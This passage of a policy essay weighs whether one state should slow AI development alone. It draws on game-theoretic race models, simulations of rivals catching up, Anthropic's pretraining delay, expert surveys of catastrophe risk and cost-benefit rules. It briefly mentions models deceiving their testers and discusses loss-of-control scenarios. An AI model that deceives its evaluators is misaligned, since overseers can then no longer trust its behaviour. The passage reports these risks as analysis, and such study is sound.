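| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues use the term Preemption for cases where racing is the only stable outcome. In these cases, each state fears the other's victory more than it fears the catastrophe. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would still prefer a joint pause to a race.

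In Trust, each state wants to pause if the other does and race if the other does. A state that expects its rival to race gains nothing by pausing alone, so it will race too, although both would be better off if both paused. Reliable promises and inspections could solve this problem.

In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so harmful that both states pause out of self-interest. Subversion is the only one of the four cases in which one state restrains itself while its rival continues. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a disaster, while the laggard races because it can win only by moving fast.

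An American calculation therefore depends heavily on whether a lead of several months is closer to the left-hand column or the right. The model provides no way to tell, because its capability gap has no unit that can be converted into months.

### What the model leaves out

Two members of the research team, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Some of the assumptions favor pausing, though the affiliation does not make the algebra wrong.

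In this model, one of the two states always builds superintelligence. If both "pause", one of them builds it safely, and neither loses anything from the delay. A pause therefore looks more like slow, perfectly careful development than a moratorium, which would postpone the benefits and might still leave some danger when work resumed.

The thresholds are also very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold for pausing alone between equal states falls from 8.86 to 2.16. The researchers describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula it only makes the winner harder to predict and reduces the speed gained by racing. Lowering the winner's advantage, W, to 0.7 has a smaller effect, reducing the threshold to 5.91.

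Some simplifications probably bias the result in the other direction. The states choose only once, so neither can pause, watch its rival and then change course. They also cannot choose something between racing and pausing, such as spending more on safety while continuing development.

Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as over as soon as one side wins, but they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. A careful winner would then have removed much less of the danger. They expect adding more countries to leave less room for pausing.

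They argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more costly, and cite open letters, opinion polls and international summits since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but we can't tell whether C is 2 or 10 from a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believe AI poses risks to humanity. They also think there is currently limited room for a moratorium.

### Why race models disagree

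Roussel and colleagues compare their results with those of *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that cut back on safety to win. By Roussel and colleagues' account, competition in that model makes disaster more likely, and knowing too much about a rival's progress raises the risk further. The model did not allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win. Under that limit, with C no higher than 1, the equally capable states in the example above would always race.

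*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, instead treats the race as a problem of trust. Roussel and colleagues summarize its argument as being that racing increases the danger of both loss of control and war between great powers, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, combined the two views in a 2026 model that also accounts for the returns states earn during the race and their beliefs about costs and timing.

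The disagreement is largely about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. States race if losing is nearly as bad as catastrophe, but want to stop together if catastrophe is much worse. Even the second view does not imply that a state should stop alone, because in a trust problem each side is better off racing if the other does. The size of the winner's advantage is also disputed. Leonard Dung, a co-author of the 2026 model, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum had earlier questioned whether winning would bring a decisive advantage.

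### When the rival learns from the leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a rival's progress depends on the leader's, which the race-or-pause game leaves out. His simulation runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers this range in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if it has no rival. Gan takes both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as assumptions.

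The follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower has less left to copy. A leader that stops completely therefore stays ahead for more than six months.

If the follower's own research speed a is constant, the catch-up time is:

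T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the speed of diffusion divided by a when the leader stops. The AI Futures Project assumes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. With a six-month lead, this requires about 80 percent of the follower's progress to come from diffusion at the start. Gan stresses that nobody has measured this share directly.

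The twelve-month catch-up time may be too long for China. In the simulation, the follower does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power. Wang's estimate suggests that China has about one seventh of American capacity, or 14 percent. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with one seventh would do its own research at about 38 percent of the leader's speed. Gan finds a catch-up time of 9.1 months at 27 percent of the leader's speed and 7.6 months at 42 percent, which puts China at around 8 months. The comparison is rough because national computing capacity includes many chips that no frontier developer uses for research.

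Gan then tests different policies for the leader while the follower races. The table shows the percentage chance of catastrophe, split by which country causes it. Displacement is the rise in the follower's risk divided by the fall in the leader's. Rounding affects some totals.

| Leader's policy | Risk from leader | Risk from follower | Total risk | Displacement (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 67 | 13 | 80 | |
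| 12-month pause with safety research | 19 | 10 | 29 | −0.1 |
| Full speed, 25% of computing power for safety | 41 | 16 | 57 | 0.1 |
| 5% for research, 25% for safety | 11 | 31 | 41 | 0.3 |
| 12-month pause without safety research | 53 | 18 | 71 | 0.4 |
| 0.85% for research, 25% for safety | 4 | 64 | 67 | 0.8 |
| Older models only for AI research | 51 | 36 | 87 | 1.4 |
| Monthly limit on risk | 49 | 47 | 97 | 1.9 |

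A one-year pause works well here because it comes at the start. The follower spends the year reaching the level at which the leader stopped, and the model assigns the follower no risk until then. But the pause works well only if the leader uses it for safety research. If the leader instead gives all its computing power to customers, total risk falls only to 71 percent.

The last two policies in the table increase the total risk, even though both make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe. A monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing one from 75 to 65 percent, and requiring researchers to use older models lowers it to 68 percent. But both policies slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and this lets the follower catch up, with equally powerful but less safe systems. A government that tested these policies only against its own developers' behavior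 would wrongly conclude that they reduce the total risk.

Most of the good results depend on assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. If the follower continues until it finishes too, the one-year pause lowers total risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The difference between 29 and 94 percent comes entirely from what happens after the first country finishes, which neither this model nor the race-or-pause game explains.

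In this second case of the simulation, publishing safety research helps most when the leader also takes time to do the research. With the one-year pause, total risk falls from 94 to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Without the pause, the risk is still 94 percent even if the follower adopts half.

A pause has less effect when development takes longer. If the leader would need 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a well-timed pause of about a year lowers total risk from 87 to 49 percent, still assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. Gan's numbers are more useful for showing how displacement arises than for estimating its size.

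### Longer pauses

In Gan's main example, the follower overtakes the leader if the leader pauses alone for more than 12 months. The leader can slow down for longer if it keeps some research going, but to finish first it must devote at least about 0.85 percent of its computing power to that research. At that minimum, the leader itself causes very little risk, but the process takes 47 months and the follower causes most of the risk.

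If the rival pauses too, the leader can stop for longer, although the rival could still break its promise. In a two-year mutual pause that Gan simulates, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the pause at the start, 8.61 months at the halfway point and 5.74 months at the end. The time falls even though neither side's AI has improved, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later can advance faster. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond to a later breach.

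If the first to finish ends the danger for both, a one-year mutual pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. A two-year mutual pause lowers the chance to 7 percent. On these assumptions, the leader can get most of the benefit of a short pause without its rival's cooperation, but needs that cooperation for a longer one.

The leader can also gain time by making itself harder to copy. In Gan's simulation, halving diffusion, for example through better security, lengthens the possible unilateral pause from 12 to 15.2 months and lowers total risk from 29 to 18 percent. An estimate of displacement should therefore account for export controls and other policies that affect the rival.

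### Anthropic's delay

One company, Anthropic, provided a small example of unilateral restraint when it postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that pretraining had been moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

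Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that a six-week delay in training at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 5 to 7 percent of the training delay. Other research at Anthropic would continue during the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

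Other rules cause delays closer to their stated length. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this up through the fastest period of progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

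Lifland calls waiting periods promising, while in Gan's simulation a similar rule limiting AI research to older models increases total risk. The two results are compatible because Lifland reports how long the rule would delay AI, and Gan estimates who would cause a catastrophe if a rival kept going. A lag shorter than Gan's might also help the rival less.

The estimate of two to three days measures only delay, so it leaves out two other benefits Anthropic hoped for. Better alignment would make the next model less dangerous whenever it arrived, and better security would make that model harder for rivals to steal.

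The effect of one company's restraint is only a rough guide to the effect of a state's. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so when one slows down, domestic competitors can quickly take its place. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic on a pause by a single company: "It would change who the front-runner is." A national law would bind all American developers and could also cover their other research, so only foreign developers could take their place. Foreign governments would also be more likely to respond to a law, and might slow down in return or see an opportunity to get ahead.

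### How much time safety needs

The value of r depends on what researchers can achieve during a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If China needs 8 to 12 months to catch up with a halted American industry, a unilateral pause might provide most of the time Amodei has in mind, but only a small part of what Lifland considers necessary.

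Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Much of the value of such a pause would come from changing what China does, and a unilateral calculation leaves that benefit out.

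## Step two: estimating how likely catastrophe is, and deciding when nobody knows

Displacement is only a share, so an analyst also needs to know how large the risk is. For ozone, the EPA could estimate the risk from measurements. Researchers had compared skin cancer rates in places with more and less ultraviolet light. Their results gave the agency a value for each dose-response coefficient and a standard error, a statistical measure of how far off the value might be.

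No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts have no past cases to work from and rely mostly on expert judgment. Some also break the argument for danger into steps and estimate each one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six claims, for example that AI systems able to plan and act strategically will be feasible by 2070. He gave each claim a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six numbers to get about 5 percent. He gave two of the claims 40 percent. Someone who gave both 80 percent would get about 20 percent from the same argument. Splitting up the argument makes it easier to see where people disagree, but each probability is still a judgment.

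Warning signs are even harder to use. When a model deceives its testers, researchers learn that this kind of failure is possible, but nobody knows how to turn a count of such incidents into a probability of catastrophe.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle decisions on their own. In aviation, by contrast, engineers can check their estimates against component tests and accident records. Under American guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

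### What the surveys found

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey that 170 of 549 invited people answered in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 18 percent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13 percent to "on balance bad".

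The groups behind this average gave very different estimates. People who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18 percent, and those who had attended conferences on human-level AI put it at 24 percent. Members of a Greek association of AI researchers put it at 6 percent, and the most-cited authors in the field put it at 8 percent.

The best-known survey is much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They gave different groups, chosen at random, different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

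| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

Only 15 percent of the people invited took part in the survey, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues described the topic only vaguely in their invitations and offered everyone $50. They also looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found nothing that would change the results much. *Scientific American* criticized the survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that some of the criticism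 comes from misunderstandings.

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that therefore brought experts together with superforecasters, people who have predicted short-term events unusually well. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the median was about 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

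*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. In the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about the danger and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, but neither group changed its views much.

The institute's newest results come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers from May and June 2026. It again asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but this time in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert answered:

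| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The gap of 8 percentage points does not measure the benefit of restraint. One state cannot move the whole world from the rapid scenario to the slow one while its rivals continue. Progress might also be slow because the remaining technical problems are hard, which is different from a law holding developers back.

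A study from late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher numbers for the near future. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts thought that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

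### Why the answers differ so much

Much of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe. The Delphi study included any event that caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That $100 billion threshold is 0.2 percent of the $50 trillion loss in the introduction's hypothetical example. An analyst who combined the 21.5 percent probability with a $50 trillion loss would be applying it to a much larger event than the one it describes.

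Estimates can be inconsistent even when the definitions are similar. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of a smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought it 62 percent likely by 2050 and, if it happened at all, 25 percent likely by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5 percent to an event that needs a million deaths, which should be less likely than one that needs only 50. Their estimate may be higher partly because they also counted severe harm to things such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10 percent.

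The 2023 survey has a similar inconsistency. Extinction caused by humans losing control of AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet the median estimate was 10 percent for the narrower outcome and 5 percent for the broader one. Each question went to a large, random group, so the wording probably caused the gap. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when participants had first seen the odds of other rare events.

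Readers can also mistake what a survey asked. In an early report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The time horizon also matters. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent estimates from researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These numbers are not directly comparable,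 since a constant risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to 65 percent over a century.

Williams's condition also affects how an analyst can use his number. An estimate that allows for future regulation is too low to use as a baseline, because it already includes some of the policy's benefit.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of about 50 percent when organizers put a version of the 2023 question to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organizers had added a phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates from well-known researchers that range from zero (Yann LeCun) to almost 100 percent (Roman Yampolskiy).

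*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to read about them. The survey does not show which explanation is right, so it does not justify giving the worried camp more weight.

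Asking more respondents does not solve the problem if they all draw on the same arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The models were trained largely on human writing, including writing about this question, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions.

### Where the 15 percent comes from

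The race-or-pause model in step one assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winning state has raced. Roussel and colleagues call this figure "empirically grounded". They note that median forecasts of extinction are often about 5 percent, but say experts think catastrophe in a broader sense, such as a permanent loss of human control, is much more likely. They cite the 2023 survey, in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and Müller and Bostrom, who reported a combined 31 percent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes.

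This evidence does not support an estimate of 15 percent. The 5 percent median and the 38 to 51 percent come from the same questions in the same survey, so they cannot show that experts consider a broader kind of catastrophe more likely. The 38 to 51 percent is also a share of respondents, not a probability. The 31 percent includes the 13 percent that respondents gave to outcomes that are merely "on balance bad". Without those outcomes, it falls to 18 percent, and to between 6 and 8 percent in the two more technical groups.

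The model also needs the chance of catastrophe when a state has raced and won, which the surveys don't provide. Survey respondents were presumably averaging over many futures, including some in which developers are careful or nobody builds superintelligence. If half of those futures carried no risk, an overall estimate of 5 percent would mean 10 percent in the other half. So 15 percent, which is close to the survey's means, is reasonable, but it is still a guess. At 15 percent, one of two equal states should pause alone only if a catastrophe would be at least about 9 times as bad as winning is good. If the true figure were 5 percent and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the threshold would be about 32 times.

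### How far a good record should count

One way to choose between experts is to check their past predictions. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had predicted nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The revision suggests their earlier forecasts were too low, though nobody can check the long-range ones yet.

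The 2023 survey is a clearer case of researchers underestimating AI progress. Its respondents expected it to take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results by one of its models.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group of forecasters, three quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI more than a 10 percent chance. The group's median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. It may be too quick to conclude from this that people who were right about progress are also right about the danger, and that the superforecasters' low estimates deserve little weight.

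The chance of catastrophe depends on how likely powerful AI is and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Past forecasts have tested only beliefs about the first. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 2026 panel's figures for 2100, which are 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. If she thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely and slow progress 80 percent, her overall estimate is 3.6 percent. If she then learns that she has badly underestimated AI and raises the chance of rapid progress to 70 percent, her estimate more than doubles, to 7.6 percent. Most of that new estimate comes from the panel's 10 percent figure, which no track record has tested.

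Faster progress could change that 10 percent too. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some, however, thought smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Past underestimates of progress are therefore a good reason to distrust risk estimates that are low because the forecaster expected slow progress, but not those from forecasters who expected rapid progress and still thought people would handle it safely.

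### Four rules for deciding

A government must choose even if it trusts none of these numbers, since carrying on as before is also a choice. In the introduction's example, a state faces a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $50 trillion, and restraint costing $200 billion would lower the chance to 4 percent. Four common decision rules can give different answers to this example.

The **expected value** rule, which the introduction's formula applies, weights each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. Under this rule, restraint comes out $300 billion ahead by removing a fifth of the risk. The next table varies the initial risk and keeps that fraction, the loss and the cost the same.

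| Source of the estimate | Initial risk | Benefit ($ billion) | Net gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction | 0.38% | 38 | −162 |
| Experts in 2026, slow progress | 2% | 200 | 0 |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | 500 | 300 |
| Experts in 2026, rapid progress | 10% | 1,000 | 800 |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | 1,620 | 1,420 |

These estimates describe different harms, so a real analysis would also have to use a different loss for each. But the disagreement about probability is enough by itself to turn a large net gain into a net loss. Even within the 2023 survey, the net gain is nearly five times as large with the mean as with the median. An expected-value calculation should use the mean if every respondent deserves equal weight, though the mean gives a small number of very worried researchers a great deal of influence.

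**Break-even analysis** finds the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a policy's cost. This break-even reduction is the cost divided by the loss, here $200 billion divided by $50 trillion, or 0.4 percentage points. The American guidance on regulatory analysis that the government reinstated in 2025 recommends this approach when officials cannot put a number on important benefits. They need to judge only whether restraint would lower the risk by at least 0.4 points, not whether the risk is 5 or 10 percent.

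That test can still be hard to meet for a state that acts alone. If displacement is 64 percent, as between the equal rivals in step one, the state must remove 1.1 percentage points of risk at home to lower the total by 0.4. If displacement is 90 percent, it must remove 4 points. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is right, even eliminating the whole risk would not be worth $200 billion. Break-even analysis narrows the question, but the state still has to judge how likely catastrophe is.

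**Maximin** ignores probabilities. It compares the worst possible result of each option and picks the least bad. Here it favors continuing, although people often assume it favors caution. If the state continues, the worst case is a loss of $50 trillion. If it restrains its developers, the catastrophe may still happen, and the state will have lost $50.2 trillion. Maximin favors restraint only if restraint rules out the catastrophe, and one state's restraint can rarely do that while its rivals continue.

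When a policy does rule out the worst case, following maximin can lead the state to spend too much. The state would spend $49 trillion to prevent a $50 trillion loss even if the chance of that loss were one in a billion.

Under a rule of **precaution limited by cost**, a government acts against a possible catastrophe without waiting for proof, as long as the cost is acceptable. If it is willing to spend up to $250 billion, restraint passes even if it lowers the risk only from 5 to 4.9 percent, in which case the government loses $150 billion in expected value. The rule works better if the government also considers how much the policy would lower the risk. Choosing a spending limit already involves a guess about this, because $250 billion is worth spending only if the policy lowers the risk by at least half a percentage point.

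Safety regulators often set a limit on the risk itself. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk unacceptable if a member of the public faces more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from it each year, according to Koessler and colleagues. The survey's median of a 5 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times that limit. That looks alarming, but a regulator can close an unsafe plant, whereas a state cannot remove the risk from foreign AI by restraining its own developers.

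### The legal debate

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis argues against regulating AI to prevent existential catastrophe. He thinks fears of hostile machines are exaggerated because they wrongly attribute human motives to computers. He also thinks governments could not verify a worldwide ban, so a country that gave up AI would leave its military uses to less scrupulous states. Slowing AI would also be risky, he argues, because AI could help people foresee and manage other dangers. He would rather governments support the development of safe AI.

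His point about motives is the weakest, because a system can do great harm without hostility if it pursues a badly chosen goal. In the 2023 survey, 54 percent of the researchers who considered this problem called it very important or among the most important in their field. His argument about rivals is stronger. In effect, he claims that displacement is close to or above 100 percent, and at that level restraint fails even if the danger is real. But displacement may be much lower when a country has a long lead, and his preferred policy of supporting safe AI can also reduce risk abroad.

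Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm, and on the right to life in human rights law, which can require states to protect people from threats as well as to avoid killing them. They accept that most experts who warn about extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely.

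A legal duty to act is a good answer to the objection that the danger is speculative, but it does not solve the problem of rivals. That problem would disappear if every state obeyed the duty, but a unilateral calculation assumes that the others do not. A state with this duty also still has to work out which action would lower the risk.

Sunstein takes a position between these two. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He thinks it may make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and officials cannot assign probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Even then, he sees a problem with the rule if avoiding the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. New technologies may also bring what he calls "miracles", extremely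 good outcomes whose probability is just as uncertain.

Whether AI fits his exception depends on whether the survey estimates count as probabilities. Some people would say they don't, because the answers depend so much on how the questions are worded and who is asked. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that cost-benefit analysis often has to use imprecise and disputed probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. A sensible compromise is to treat the estimates as a range and see where the decision changes. In the example, restraint is worthwhile if the initial risk is above 2 percent. Most expert estimates for this century are above that threshold, but the superforecasters' estimate for extinction is below it.

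### Tiny probabilities and dangerous remedies

Expected value becomes a poor guide when the possible loss has no limit, because it can justify almost any precaution. If someone values humanity's entire future at a billion trillion dollars, a policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth $1 trillion. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

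Courts have already faced a claim of this kind. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued to stop it from starting up because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) argues that the usual legal balancing of harms breaks down when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. Expert testimony was also a problem because physicists' careers depended on such research. AI researchers often have a similar stake in their field.

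*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that Pascal's mugging is not relevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. That is true of the total risk in most surveys, but a policy's benefit depends on how much it changes the risk, and one state's restraint might change it very little. A national calculation is less exposed to Pascal's mugging because it counts only the losses of one country's people. With a loss of $50 trillion, lowering the risk by one in a billion is worth $50,000.

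Restraint can also lead to catastrophe. A rival might use decisive AI to dominate the country that held back, or a pandemic might kill millions whom better AI could have saved. If a state thinks restraint makes domination by a rival possible, and that domination would cost it $60 trillion, more than the $50 trillion AI catastrophe, the state should race under maximin. Precaution can support either side, depending on which disaster people are trying to prevent. To choose, the state has to compare how likely the two disasters are, though maximin and precaution were supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

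## Step three: putting a value on the loss to one country

The $50 trillion loss in the earlier examples was a round number for illustration. A real analysis would have to add up the separate losses, and in the worst cases nearly all of the total would come from deaths. At $10 million a life, $50 trillion equals 5 million deaths. The deaths of all 330 million Americans would come to $3,300 trillion, more than a hundred times the country's yearly output.

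### Where the value of a life comes from

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Economists compare pay in jobs that differ in danger and try to adjust for other differences, such as skill. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for $1,000 more in yearly pay, the VSL is $10 million. Other researchers ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk. Both methods can be badly off, because workers may misjudge how dangerous their jobs are and people who answer a survey don't have to pay the amount they name.

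EPA (2024) recommends a value per statistical life of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. This is the mean of a curve fitted to 26 estimates, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2024), in *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life*, trace EPA's figure to 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991. EPA acknowledges that the studies may reflect outdated attitudes to risk.

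The Department of Health and Human Services relies on a newer review of the research. Its central value is $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The central value is almost the same as the Department of Transportation's.

Economists also disagree about whether the value should depend on age. *A Tale of the Tails* criticizes both premiums for children and discounts for old people. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on VSL, partly because the guidance could seem to inflate benefits. Age matters less for a catastrophe that strikes everyone, because an average value then fits the population affected.

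Officials can also decline to put a value on health. In January 2026 EPA stopped giving a money value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ground-level ozone, an ingredient of smog (The Regulatory Review, *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits*, 2026), because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, object that EPA still counts costs, which are also uncertain. The benefits of restraining AI are far more uncertain than those of cleaner air, so an agency that followed this practice would count only the costs of restraint.

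### Jones's rule for spending on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to estimate how much a society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. People would pay this amount once to protect all their remaining years. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 6 percent of GDP a year. That much would be worth spending to remove the whole risk, but safety spending may remove only a little of it.

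Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. He does not claim that this was the right amount.

In his model, a single decision maker has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If people survive, their remaining lives have the value V. The decision maker chooses x to maximize:

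u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction people get from consumption, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar for safety does exactly as much good as one more dollar of consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives Jones's rule:

x/c = η × δ × v

The ratio of spending to consumption should equal effectiveness times risk times the value of life. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life, v, is what a person's remaining years are worth as a multiple of consumption.

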